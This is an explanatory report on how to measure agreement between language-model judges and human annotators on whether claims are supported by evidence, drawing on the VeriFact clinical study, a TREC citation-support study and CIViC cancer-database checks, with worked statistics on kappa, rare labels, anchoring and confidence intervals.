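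A model in which two labels are equally hard to judge shows how large the effect is. Suppose that 90% of claims are truly supported and that three raters each choose the wrong label 5% of the time, independently and equally often for both kinds of claim. Any two raters then agree on 90.5% of claims (0.95² + 0.05²). Gwet proved that this figure doesn't depend on how common each label is, as long as each rater's error rate is the same for both.

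Out of 1,000 claims, the three raters will call about 772 supported and 86 not supported unanimously, and split two to one on the remaining 142. Every split claim has at least one vote for each label, so all 142 are in both subsets:

- Where someone said "supported", there are 772 + 142 = 914 claims, and average agreement is (772 + 142/3) / 914, or about 90%.
- Where someone said "not supported", there are 86 + 142 = 228 claims, and average agreement is (86 + 142/3) / 228, or about 58%.

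The disputes are the same in both cases, but they weigh more in the smaller subset because it has only 86 unanimous claims to offset them. About 128 of the subset's 228 claims are actually supported and are there only because somebody made a mistake.

With two labels, agreement on the claims with at least one vote for the label can be calculated more quickly as 1 minus the overall disagreement divided by those claims' share of the data set. Here this gives 1 − 0.095 / 0.228, or 58% again. Since that share can't exceed 1, agreement in the subset can never be higher than in the whole data set.

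The next table keeps the raters and their 5% error rate and changes only the share of claims that are truly supported.

| Truly supported | Overall agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Label-specific agreement on "not supported" | Agreement where someone said "not supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 91% | 83% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 79% | 70% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 66% | 58% |
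| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% | 49% |
| 98% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 30% | 41% |

If 90% of claims are supported and raters are wrong 5% of the time, the rarity of unsupported claims and the way the subset is chosen are enough to lower agreement from 90% to 58%. Only a figure below 58% needs another explanation, such as vague definitions, difficult records or careless annotators. The clinicians in VeriFact agreed 31% to 51% of the time in the subsets for the two negative labels, which leaves a gap to explain, but a much smaller one than a comparison with 90% would suggest.

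The 58% benchmark has to be recalculated for each data set from its own label frequencies and overall agreement. With the same share of supported claims, it would be 74% for raters who are wrong 2% of the time and 48% for raters who are wrong 10% of the time. A third label changes the calculation, because three-way splits become possible and some disagreements are between the other two labels. Annotators also tend to make mistakes on the same hard claims, while the calculation spreads errors evenly across claims.

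Label-specific agreement and PPV also fall as a label gets rarer. Sensitivity is unaffected only if the reference labels are perfect, in which case a judge with a 5% error rate finds 95% of the unsupported claims however few there are. Suppose instead that 90% of 1,000 claims are supported and the reference is a single annotator who also errs 5% of the time. The annotator labels 140 claims "not supported", 45 of them wrongly. The judge will disagree with most of those 45 labels, so its measured sensitivity is about 66%. If the reference is the majority vote of three such annotators, most of their individual errors are outvoted and the measured sensitivity is about 89%.

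### What to report

Readers can calculate all of these measures, and others the researchers didn't think of, from the full cross-table of counts for a judge and a reference. Thakur and colleagues published one for TREC. Such a table can't show how the annotators split before they settled on a reference label, so a study with several annotators should also release their individual labels.

If there is room for only a few numbers, the most useful are sensitivity and PPV for each label, along with the number of claims behind them. Percent agreement is fine as a headline figure if the constant-judge baseline appears beside it. Kappa helps with comparison to other studies, but only when reported with the label frequencies, and it does not show whether a judge catches unsupported claims. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) cautions more generally that chance-corrected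 measures give a broad picture and cannot answer every specific question about a study.

Figures for rare labels also need confidence intervals, which will often be wide. In the table of 100 claims, the judge found two of the six unsupported ones, so its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%, a range that hardly distinguishes a good judge from a bad one. To narrow it, researchers need more unsupported claims, but drawing more claims from the same mix would add only about six for every 100.

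The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that claims are independent, but claims from one document share a source, a topic and often the same annotators. In VeriFact, each clinician labelled every claim for 12 patients, so a strict clinician would affect well over a thousand labels. Chung and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, recomputing the score on 1,000 new samples drawn at random from the data. Their methods section does not mention drawing whole patients. If the bootstrap drew single claims, the intervals are probably too narrow.

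A bootstrap that accounts for the grouping draws 100 patients with replacement, keeps all the claims of each patient drawn, and recomputes the score. The resulting interval can be much wider than one that treats claims as independent, even when claims from the same document are only slightly alike. With 100 claims per document and a correlation of 0.05 between matches within a document, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six, times as large as for independent claims, which makes the interval about 2.4 times as wide.

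The choice of annotators also adds uncertainty to an agreement score. Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that earlier variance formulas for agreement accounted for the sampling of cases but not of raters. A confidence interval based on those formulas describes how the score might change with other claims but the same annotators. A hospital that plans to compare the judge with its own doctors would need a wider interval that also accounts for the change of annotators.

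## Collecting human labels and checking how far people agree

Before scoring a judge, researchers must decide which claims people will label, who will label them, what the annotators may look at and how to settle disagreements. Each decision affects the score. Labelling is also the time-consuming part of the work. The 25 clinicians in VeriFact spent 1,618 hours on it, about two and a half minutes per label.

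### Choosing the claims

Chung and colleagues drew their 100 patients at random from a public archive of hospital records, and the clinicians labelled every claim in both accounts of each patient's stay. Each label is therefore about as common in the data as in texts of this kind. However, each patient needed at least ten earlier notes on file. This excluded patients with few notes, and claims about them would more often be labelled Not Addressed.

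In the TREC study, systems could cite up to 20 passages for one sentence, and Thakur and colleagues could not have people read them all. To cover more topics, they had assessors read only the first cited passage. A sentence labeled No Support may therefore be well supported by its second citation. The label is right for the sentence and its first cited passage, but it does not show whether the sentence is supported by all its citations taken together.

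Sampling by the judge's verdicts, for example half from the claims it accepted and half from those it flagged, can find unsupported claims with fewer labels than enlarging a random sample. Suppose a judge has accepted 950 of 1,000 claims and flagged 50. People label all 50 flagged claims and 50 of the accepted ones, and find 40 unsupported claims among the flagged and two among the accepted. The positive predictive value of a flag (also called precision) is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and needs no correction because people labeled every flagged claim. Sensitivity (also called recall) does need correction. People read only one in 19 of the accepted claims, so the two unsupported claims they found there represent about 38 among all 950. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 40 / (40 + 38), or 51%, compared with 95% (40 out of 42) without the correction.

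*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) examines entries in CIViC, a public database on what particular mutations mean for the diagnosis and treatment of cancer. Anyone can add an entry, each entry cites a scientific article, and a small team of editors has to check them all. Reisle and colleagues had a language model compare 1,431 entries with their articles, three times each. An expert then reviewed the 278 entries on which at least one run gave an unexpected label. Of the 245 that the expert could check against the article's text, 91 (37%) needed correction, had already been rejected or were already awaiting revision.

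This review gives a fairly reliable estimate of the model's precision, but it can't show how many errors the model missed among the other 1,153 entries. To estimate that, the researchers also reviewed 90 entries drawn at random. They found four errors among the 14 flagged entries and three among the 76 unflagged ones, and concluded that checking only flagged entries would catch more than half of all errors. Because they found only seven errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

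Combining the two reviews gives a somewhat better estimate. If three in 76 unflagged entries are wrong, the model missed about 46 errors in the whole set. It found 91, so its recall would be about 67%. That figure is rough, because three cases are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 1%, which would put recall at about 90%, to 11%, which would put it at about 40%. To narrow this range, the researchers would have to read several hundred unflagged entries, nearly all of them correct, rather than more flagged ones.

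Researchers can also create the negatives artificially. *CIViC-Fact*, the data set that Reisle and colleagues built to test judges, has three labels in nearly equal numbers: supports, refutes and "not enough information". More than half of its claims are altered or invented. A program replaced the disease in a claim with a broader or narrower term, reversed the stated effect, or combined mutations, diseases and drugs from an article into a new claim. This method produces thousands of negatives with little effort, but a judge that detects a reversed drug effect may still miss the mistakes that people and models actually make. Agreement figures from a balanced set are also hard to compare with those from VeriFact, where most claims are supported.

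### The annotators and what they can look up

VeriFact's annotators were physicians from several specialties, including anesthesiology, pediatrics, internal medicine, neurology and emergency medicine. They had practised for five years on average, with a standard deviation of more than nine, so the group must have mixed many junior doctors with a few very experienced ones. All of them also co-authored the study, which gave them a reason to label carefully but also an interest in the result. The labelling screen offered some protection against bias by hiding the judge's verdict and the origin of each claim.

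Each of the 25 clinicians labelled all the claims for 12 randomly assigned patients, so each of the 100 patients had three clinicians. Random assignment prevented clinicians from choosing the cases they found easy. Because the same three people labelled every claim about a patient, agreement can be low for that patient because the record is confusing or because one clinician is unusually strict. The clinicians also saw much of the same information twice, first in whole sentences and then in the simple claims extracted from them. They were told to treat each claim independently, but they would have found it hard to forget what they had just looked up.

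The clinicians could search the record by keyword in any PDF reader. Half of the patients had 25 notes or more, and a typical note had about 375 words, so a mid-sized record has around 9,000 words. A clinician needs to find only one supporting passage to label a claim Supported, but has to be satisfied that the record contains no relevant passage to label it Not Addressed. A keyword search can't fully establish that. For example, one note reproduced in the study's appendix records "No emesis", which a search for "vomiting" would miss.

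The experts who reviewed *CIViC-Fact* had an easier task, because they received the relevant sentences from the article along with the claim. As in the TREC study, none of them could have missed evidence on another page. But unlike VeriFact's labels, theirs can't be used to check whether a system retrieved the right evidence.

VeriFact's clinicians did not see the summary that a claim came from. This put them in the same position as the judge, but a sentence that was clear in context may have been vague on its own. The screen had a comment field and an optional box for marking claims that were hard to label. Such a box is easy to add, and it can help researchers distinguish a careless label from one the annotator was unsure about.

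### Showing annotators the judge's label

Asking people to correct the judge's labels is usually faster than having them label from scratch, but it risks anchoring, where people accept a label they would not have chosen on their own. The reference labels then move towards the judge's, and agreement rises even though the judge is no better.

The TREC study allows a rough comparison of labelling with and without seeing GPT-4o's label first. Assessors chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 pairs on the 22 topics they labelled from scratch, and for 72% of 4,165 pairs on the 14 topics where they saw its label first. Thakur and colleagues' published counts also show how often assessors agreed with each of GPT-4o's labels.

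| GPT-4o's label | Same label from assessors working from scratch | Same label from assessors who saw GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Full Support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial Support | 33% | 59% |
| No Support | 76% | 84% |
| All pairs | 56% | 72% |

The topics were different, so the 16-point gap is not a clean measure of anchoring. Some questions lead to answers that are easier to check, and with only 22 and 14 topics, a few easy ones could noticeably shift the average. Differences in label frequencies don't explain the gap, because Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same counts, also rises, from 0.33 to 0.57.

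The pattern is roughly what anchoring would produce. Agreement rose most for Partial Support, which leaves the most to the assessor's discretion. The most serious conflicts, in which GPT-4o chose Full Support and the assessor chose No Support, did not become rarer (5.9% of pairs when assessors labelled from scratch, 6.3% when they could see GPT-4o's label). An assessor who is undecided between two neighbouring labels may well accept the one shown, but will still object to a label that looks plainly wrong.

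Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors who saw GPT-4o's label changed it mostly to correct obvious mistakes. Their follow-up doesn't support this very well. Another person relabelled a random sample of the disagreements, and on the topics where assessors had seen GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37%. If most of the changes had corrected obvious mistakes, this person should have agreed with the assessors much more often than with GPT-4o.

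To measure anchoring properly, researchers would take pairs from the same topics and randomly choose which ones to show with the judge's label. A few hundred pairs in each condition would be enough to detect a gap as large as TREC's. Without such a test, 56% is the safer estimate of how often GPT-4o and the assessors agree. Edited labels may be good enough for training a model or cleaning a database, but they are a poor reference for scoring the judge that suggested them.

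A milder form of the problem can arise even when the label is hidden. The expert who reviewed the 278 CIViC entries knew that the model had flagged all of them, and people who expect an error tend to look harder for it. Mixing in unflagged entries without marking them would have avoided this.

### Combining the votes

In VeriFact, three annotators each chose one of three labels for a claim. For 478 claims (3.6%), all three chose differently, so there was no majority. Two further clinicians labelled these claims independently. If they agreed, their label had three of the five votes. If they disagreed, they discussed the claim with a third clinician until they reached a consensus. According to *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the final labels represent the combined judgment of 27 clinicians.

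Dropping the 478 claims would have removed some of the hardest cases and made both people and the judge look better. The adjudicated labels may still be wrong, though. When five or six doctors can't readily agree on a claim, a judge that picks the label rejected in adjudication makes a different kind of error from one that accepts an invented diagnosis.

A majority label also doesn't show how narrow the majority was. The published counts imply that the clinicians were unanimous on 8,842 of the 13,290 claims (67%), split two to one on 3,970 (30%), and all disagreed on 478 (4%). In the two-to-one splits, the reference label would have been different or undecided if one clinician in the majority had voted otherwise. The split sizes follow from how many claims received each label from at least one clinician, which was 10,835 for Supported, 3,402 for Not Supported and 3,979 for Not Addressed.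 These counts add up to 18,216, which is 4,926 more than the number of claims, because a claim is counted once for each different label it received. The 478 three-way splits account for 956 of the excess, so the remaining 3,970 must be two-to-one splits.

The TREC study had one assessor per pair, so there were no votes to combine. In *CIViC-Fact*, each genuine database entry records whether the article supports the claim, and that record is the label unless an annotator overrode it. Experts then checked a sample.

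### How far the clinicians agreed

The January 2025 preprint of VeriFact has 13,290 claims. The December 2025 *NEJM AI* article has 13,070 and again gives 88.5% as the highest agreement between clinicians, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. The August 2026 data release matches the article. It omits claims repeated word for word within a document, which may explain the difference of 220. The 1,618 hours, the 478 three-way splits and all the figures in the next table come from the preprint.

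The table shows the average percent agreement between pairs of clinicians. Each of the last three rows covers only the claims for which at least one of the three clinicians chose that row's label.

| Claims included | Model-written text, simple claims | Model-written text, sentences | Human-written text, simple claims | Human-written text, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (13,290) | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
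| Someone chose Supported (10,835) | 88.7% | 84.9% | 75.5% | 65.8% |
| Someone chose Not Supported (3,402) | 34.0% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| Someone chose Not Addressed (3,979) | 31.1% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

Chung and colleagues describe 88.5% in their abstract as the "highest agreement between clinicians". This figure is an average over all pairs of clinicians, not the score of the pair who agreed most, and it covers only the kind of claim on which agreement was highest. The average for all 13,290 claims is about 76%, calculated from the numbers of unanimous and split votes.

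Agreement depends more on who wrote the text than on how it was divided. It is 15 to 18 points lower for human-written text than for model-written text, but only four to seven points lower for sentences than for simple claims. The model wrote its summaries from the same notes that the clinicians searched, so most of its claims were easy to find there. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had other sources, and many of their statements have no clear counterpart in the notes.

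**Not Supported.** If at least one clinician chose this label, agreement was between 31% and 34% for every kind of text. That is close to the 33% of a two-to-one split, which suggests that nearly all these claims were split. But a mixture of unanimous claims (100%) and three-way splits (0%) could produce the same average, so the number of three-way splits has to come into the calculation. All 478 belong to this group, since each has one vote for every label, and they make up 14% of its 3,402 claims. Let u be the unanimous share and s the share with a two-to-one split:

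u + s + 0.14 = 1

u + s/3 = 0.33

Solving for u gives (3 × 0.33 − 1 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.065, so only about 6% or 7% of the claims, or about 220, were unanimously Not Supported. This is an estimate because 33% is an approximate average of the four percentages, and the preprint doesn't give the number of claims behind each one. Using the lowest of the four would give 4%, and the highest would give 8%. The data release includes each clinician's labels, so researchers with access to it can get an exact count.

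When one of these doctors labeled a claim Not Supported, at least one of the other two almost always chose a different label. At least one doctor chose Not Supported for about 3,180 of the 4,448 claims without a unanimous label.

Agreement on claims with at least one vote for **Not Addressed** was 31% in model-written text, about the same as for Not Supported. In human-written text it was 46% for simple claims and 51% for sentences. By the same calculation, the clinicians were unanimous on at least 19% of those simple claims and at least 26% of those sentences. Not Addressed is common in human-written text, and the clinicians could often agree that a statement was missing from the record when there were many such statements.

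### How much rarity explains

Even equally careful annotators agree less often on claims with a vote for a rare label, for the reasons given in "Choosing measures of agreement". Extending the model used there to three labels can show how much of the drop this explains. The extension assumes that the clinicians choose a wrong label equally often for every kind of claim and divide their errors evenly between the two wrong labels. With an error rate of 13%, and about 77% of claims truly Supported, 9% Not Supported and 14% Not Addressed, the model comes close to reproducing both the overall agreement of 76% and the number of claims in each group.

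This model predicts 46% agreement on claims with at least one vote for Not Supported, but the observed figure is about 33%. The label's rarity and the way these claims are selected therefore explain about 30 points of the drop from 76%, but not the remaining 13. The model also predicts that the clinicians would be unanimous on 23% of these claims, more than three times the estimated share. So the clinicians found Not Supported harder to agree on than the other labels, and probably still would if it were common.

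The predicted agreement on Not Addressed is 52%, close to the clinicians' actual agreement on human-written text. Their agreement was lower on model-written text, as expected, because the label is much rarer there. Rarity and an ordinary rate of error could therefore explain most of the disagreement about this label.

The model is crude because it uses one error rate for all texts and, like the two-label model, treats errors as independent. The clinicians clearly found human-written text harder, but allowing a higher error rate for it lowers the prediction for Not Supported by only a point or two. The 13-point gap is therefore better evidence that some other factor is involved than of how large its effect is.

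*CIViC-Fact* offers a check on the effect of rare labels, because its three labels are about equally common. Thirteen experts from several institutions helped annotate the data set, which marks 349 claim-evidence pairs as reviewed. Reisle and colleagues report 77.9% agreement, almost the same as the average in VeriFact, and a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.65. The same percentage agreement would give a lower kappa in VeriFact, because most labels there are Supported.

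Most of the experts' disagreements were about whether the evidence was enough to decide, and few were about whether it was for or against the claim. In 88.1% of them, one expert had chosen "not enough information" and the other had chosen "supports" or "refutes". That share would have been two thirds if the experts had confused each pair of labels equally often. One dispute was over whether a detail of the claim had to appear explicitly in the article or could reasonably be inferred from it.

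Part of this pattern comes from how Reisle and colleagues made the data. Many of the "not enough information" claims are real claims in which a program replaced the disease with a broader or narrower term. Two oncology experts can easily disagree about whether evidence on one type of breast cancer is enough to support a claim about breast cancer in general. The experts would probably have agreed more often if the errors had been cruder.

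The same group also marked faults in explanations that language models had written for their verdicts. The experts agreed on individual tags, such as a logical error or a contradiction of the evidence, 60.4% of the time (kappa 0.30). When Reisle and colleagues counted only whether an expert had marked any error, agreement rose to 74.8% and kappa to 0.44.

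## Comparing the judge with the human labels, label by label

The judge in VeriFact was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024. On model-written text, it matched the clinicians' reference label on 88.8% of simple claims and 92.7% of sentences at its best. On human-written text, the figures were 64.9% and 66.8%. Despite this gap in overall agreement, a count by label suggests that the judge is better at finding unsupported claims in human-written text than in model-written text.

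### How much evidence the judge received

Each of these figures is the best of 72 that Chung and colleagues obtained with the same model. They varied the search method, the number of statements retrieved, the format, and whether the search covered the whole record or only the latest hospital stay. On simple claims from model-written text, agreement ranged from 60.6% to 88.8%. The number of statements mattered most. With the other settings fixed as in the best configuration, agreement rose from 70.9% with five statements to 88.8% with 50.

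Picking the best of 72 results on the same claims slightly overstates the judge's performance, but the second-best scored 88.6%, so luck can't explain much of the result. Chung and colleagues suggest that using more than 50 statements might help further. That seems plausible for model-written text, but on human-written sentences the best search method scored only 66.8% with 50 statements, up from 66.5% with 25.

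The published confidence intervals extend about one point either way for simple claims and less than two for sentences. These widths are consistent with about 13,500 independent observations in total, close to the 13,290 claims. The bootstrap therefore seems to have resampled individual claims rather than whole patients, which would understate the real uncertainty.

Llama 3.1 70B also wrote the model-written summaries. If it misread a note while writing, it could misread the same note while judging and accept its own mistake. The gap between the two kinds of text can't show how often this happened, because the doctors also used information the notes don't contain.

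### Which labels the judge and the clinicians confused

The next table sorts the claims by type of mismatch for the configuration that uses 50 reranked statements, drawn from the whole record and listed in date order. The middle row is the difference between agreement with three labels and agreement with the negative labels merged.

| | Model-written, simple claims | Model-written, sentences | Human-written, simple claims | Human-written, sentences |
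|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 88.8% | 92.1% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| Both negative, but different labels | 0.5% | 0.0% | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Supported on one side, negative on the other | 10.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 23.3% |

Mismatches between Not Supported and Not Addressed are almost absent from model-written text but make up more than a third of all mismatches in human-written text. Chung and colleagues report that in most of these cases the judge assigned Not Supported where the clinicians chose Not Addressed. A doctor who relied on the judge's labels would often search the notes for a conflict when the notes don't mention the matter at all.

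The judge never chose Not Addressed for sentences from model-written text. The table also shows no confusion between the negative labels for these sentences, so the judge must have labeled as Supported practically every sentence that the clinicians labeled Not Addressed. There were probably few such sentences, but they are the most likely to contain invented details.

The published AC1 values make it possible to estimate label-specific agreement as well, because AC1's chance term depends only on how often the two sides used each label. If both negative labels count as one, agreement on human-written simple claims is 79.0% and AC1 is 0.61. The chance term must then be:

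(0.79 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.46

With two labels this term equals 2π(1 − π), which gives π = 0.64. On average, then, the clinicians and the judge called 64% of these claims Supported and gave 36% a negative label. (The equation has a second solution, 0.36, but Supported was clearly the more common label.) Label-specific agreement is 1 minus the mismatches divided by the two sides' combined use of the label:

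agreement on "some negative label" = 1 − 0.21 / (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.71

The same figures imply that the judge and the human annotators both gave negative labels to about 26% of the claims. They chose different negative labels for 14.1% of all claims, so when both rejected a claim, they chose the same label less than half the time.

For model-written simple claims, the AC1 is 0.88, which is precise enough to set limits on the label-by-label figures but not to give exact values. The judge and the human annotators labelled at least 92% of the claims Supported on average, and their agreement on negative labels was at most about a third. Their agreement on Supported was about 94%, compared with 84% for human-written text.

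The judge's negative labels matched the clinicians' much better in the doctors' text, where its headline score was 24 points lower. Part of this difference arises because negative labels are rarer in model-written text. But a hospital that wants to catch errors in model-written summaries has to find rare errors, so a figure of one third or less is more informative for that task than 88.8%.

A program that always answered "Supported" would probably have agreed with the clinicians more often than the judge did on model-written simple claims. The clinicians' agreement with each other on these claims (88.5%, with an AC1 of 0.88) implies that they individually labelled at least 91% of them Supported. The program would therefore match a randomly chosen clinician at least that often, and would probably match the majority label more often still. On human-written simple claims, it would match roughly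 64% of the time, about as often as the judge. The judge is far more useful than the program on those claims because it finds many of the unsupported ones, but the three-label percentage doesn't show this.

### The judges in the journal article

The *NEJM AI* version of the study gives a best agreement of 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), a news report that also mentions weaker results on human-written notes. The article tests nine judges, which *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* lists by name:

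- Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (July 2024)
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama in the same two sizes (January 2025)
- Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters (March 2025)
- three versions of Qwen 3 with 30 or 32 billion parameters (2025)

The DeepSeek models are Llama models that DeepSeek trained further to write out their reasoning before they answer. Comparing them with plain Llama models of the same size gives a rough idea of what reasoning adds. The comparison isn't exact at 70 billion parameters, because DeepSeek started from Llama 3.3 rather than Llama 3.1.

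A blog post with the same title as the article, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), gives figures for the effects of model size and reasoning. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved agreement by 7.1% for Llama and 6.5% for the DeepSeek models, and reasoning added 4.3% to 5.1%. The large DeepSeek model did best. The post gets the article's publication date wrong, so these figures are provisional.

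Even if they are right, they don't show whether the better judges improved on the negative labels. Because so many claims are labeled Supported, a judge could gain several points just by wrongly rejecting fewer of them. The August 2026 data release includes every judge's label for each claim, so researchers with access can make the cross-tables to check.

### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

The TREC study used GPT-4o as the judge. A full cross-table is available for the 6,742 pairs that the assessors labelled from scratch. Some of the cells below are calculated from the row and column totals that Thakur and colleagues published.

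| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: Full Support | GPT-4o: Partial Support | GPT-4o: No Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Partial Support | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| No Support | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

GPT-4o matched the assessors on 56% of pairs, while always choosing Full Support would have matched them on 41%. Kappa is 0.33. Weighted kappa is higher, at 0.43 with linear weights and 0.51 with quadratic weights, because 83% of the mismatches are between adjacent labels.

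The figures for each label show where GPT-4o and the assessors differ most:

| Label | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Label-specific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Support | 75% | 66% | 0.70 |
| Partial Support | 49% | 33% | 0.39 |
| No Support | 39% | 76% | 0.52 |

GPT-4o rarely chose No Support, but when it did, the assessor usually agreed. Of the pairs that assessors labelled No Support, GPT-4o labelled 44% Partial Support and 17% Full Support, so it missed most of them. A reader who wants to remove bad citations could trust most of GPT-4o's No Support labels but would need another way to find the majority of the bad citations.

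GPT-4o chose a higher label than the assessor on 30.8% of all pairs and a lower one on 13.2%. On TREC's scoring scale, the average score was 0.53 from the assessors and 0.64 from GPT-4o. The most common mismatch, in which the assessor chose No Support and GPT-4o chose Partial Support, contributed the most to this difference.

Some of these mismatches look like the assessor's mistake. One answer said that Taylor Swift had become less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source saying she had been inexperienced but "now she's way less naive". The assessor chose No Support and GPT-4o chose Partial Support. GPT-4o's label seems right, since the passage supports at least the part about naivety.

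In other cases, GPT-4o was too strict. Another answer said Swift had dated the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner when she was 20, and that the age difference made the relationship controversial. The passage gives both ages and says the relationship may have been illegal in many states. It doesn't use the word "controversial", but a reader can easily infer it. The assessor chose Full Support, while GPT-4o chose Partial Support, which Thakur and colleagues count as an error.

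GPT-4o used the middle label for 36% of pairs, compared with 24.5% for the assessors. It moved claims there from both ends of the scale, but more up from No Support than down from Full Support. It therefore looks lenient on balance, although calling it lenient is a little too simple.

### Why the systems still came out in nearly the same order

Although GPT-4o and the assessors matched on only 56% of labels, they ranked the 45 systems similarly when Thakur and colleagues averaged the labels for each system, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.79 means that the two rankings put about 89% of the 990 pairs in the same order and differ on roughly 100.

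Both results can hold because a ranking depends only on differences between systems. GPT-4o's scores are about 0.11 higher than the assessors' on average. If every system gains about the same amount, the order doesn't change.

The remaining errors partly cancel out in the average. The cross-table gives a standard deviation of 0.39 for the difference between GPT-4o's score and the assessor's on a single pair, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. But each system had about 150 judged pairs, so if the errors were independent, the error in a system's average would be about 0.39 / √150, or 0.03. The assessors' scores for the top 16 systems alone range from 0.79 to 0.57, so errors of this size would mainly reorder systems with similar scores.

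The same calculation gives a much larger typical error for a single answer, about 0.15 on top of the general shift, because each system had only about seven judged sentences per topic on average. Thakur and colleagues found that scores for individual answers varied widely between GPT-4o and the human annotators. GPT-4o's labels are good enough to distinguish a strong system from a weak one, but they can't reliably show whether a particular answer is well supported.

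TREC's treatment of uncited sentences also raises the correlation for recall. The recall score counts every sentence without a citation as unsupported, whoever the judge is, so systems that leave many sentences uncited get low recall from both GPT-4o and the assessors, even if the two disagree about the citations. The precision score leaves these sentences out, so its correlation is the better test of the judge.

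### A strict judge and a lenient one

Llama 3.1 70B looks strict in VeriFact, where it labelled unmentioned claims Not Supported, and GPT-4o looks lenient in the TREC study, but this difference may come from the labels available. Both judges may treat text as evidence about a claim merely because it covers the same subject. With TREC's labels, this would move the claim up from No Support to Partial Support. VeriFact has no separate label for partial support, so the same reading would move the claim from Not Addressed to Not Supported.

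Some of the known errors fit this explanation. Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4o mistakenly chose Partial Support for some passages that shared the sentence's theme but supported none of it. In VeriFact, the judge labelled the cardiomyopathy claim Not Supported after finding notes on the patient's other heart problems. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the two studies used different models, prompts and sources. Running one judge on the same claims with both sets of labels would test it directly.

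In VeriFact, this tendency doesn't change the share of claims marked as supported, only the reason given for rejecting the others. In the TREC study, it raises the systems' scores. The pairs that humans labeled No Support and GPT-4o labeled Partial Support added 7.6 points to the average score, though errors in the other direction offset some of this.

### Newer judges

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used newer models to judge clinical claims that language models had backed with word-for-word quotes. It compared the labels that GPT-5 mini (August 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) gave to claims from nine models. Kappa was between 0.62 and 0.85, depending on which model had written the claims. This is much higher than the 0.33 between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors, but it measures agreement between two model judges, not between a judge and people.

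Two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In the TREC study, a second judge, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more often than with the assessors on the disputed pairs. If two judges have a high kappa with each other, swapping one for the other would change few labels, but those labels could still be wrong.

These kappas also give little evidence about agreement on unsupported claims, because GPT-5 mini labelled only 49 of the 4,209 claims unsupported or contradicted. It labelled 57% fully supported and 42% partially supported, so the kappas mostly reflect how the two judges separate full from partial support. That distinction has a large effect on the scores. For claims written by Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini's labels give a support rate of 36% if only full support counts, and 99% if partial support counts too.

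The choice of judge can matter more than these results suggest. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claim checking, two biotechnology students and two model judges rated the same 100 outputs with the same rubric. One judge had very low agreement with both students on the verdict, but agreed with them more often about whether an output was useful and safe. Checking only the safety ratings would have overstated how well this judge could decide whether a claim held up.

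The study also scored each judge on only the outputs that both students rated the same, which leaves out many hard cases and probably raises the score.

Judges can also err in opposite directions on the same task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had models decide whether answers met the items of a marking scheme, a different task from checking support. On one set of chemistry answers, two of the judges leaned towards "met" and another towards "unmet". None of the language-model judges chose "cannot assess", though it was an option. This resembles the VeriFact judge's underuse of Not Addressed, but the two labels don't mean the same thing.

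*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports the highest agreement with people. Physicians first listed the key facts that a summary of a hospital stay should contain. Several language models then judged whether each fact was in the summary, and their majority vote agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81.

### Why the results differ so much

Other differences between the TREC and VeriFact studies outweigh the length of the source in their effect on agreement. The TREC judge read a single short passage and matched people on 56% of pairs, while the VeriFact judge relied on a search through a whole medical record and reached 88.8% agreement on model-written claims. Length clearly matters within VeriFact, where the same model gained 18 points from seeing more of the record.

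The mix of labels is probably the most important of these. In the TREC data, no label covers more than 41% of pairs, so a judge can't score well by favouring one of them. GPT-4o's 56% is 15 points above what it would score by always giving the most common label, while the VeriFact judge's 88.8% is probably below the same baseline for its own data. By this measure, GPT-4o did better despite its much lower overall figure.

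The questions also differ in difficulty. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the models only had to decide whether a fact was present in a short text. TREC used a third label, Partial Support, between full support and none, and agreement was lowest on that label. Either GPT-4o or the assessor chose Partial Support in 83% of all mismatches.

Agreement also depends on how the claims were sampled. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* deliberately included many difficult outputs, which helps reveal a judge's weaknesses but lowers its agreement with the human labels compared with ordinary text. VeriFact and TREC labelled largely unselected claims, so their results are a better guide to everyday use on similar texts.

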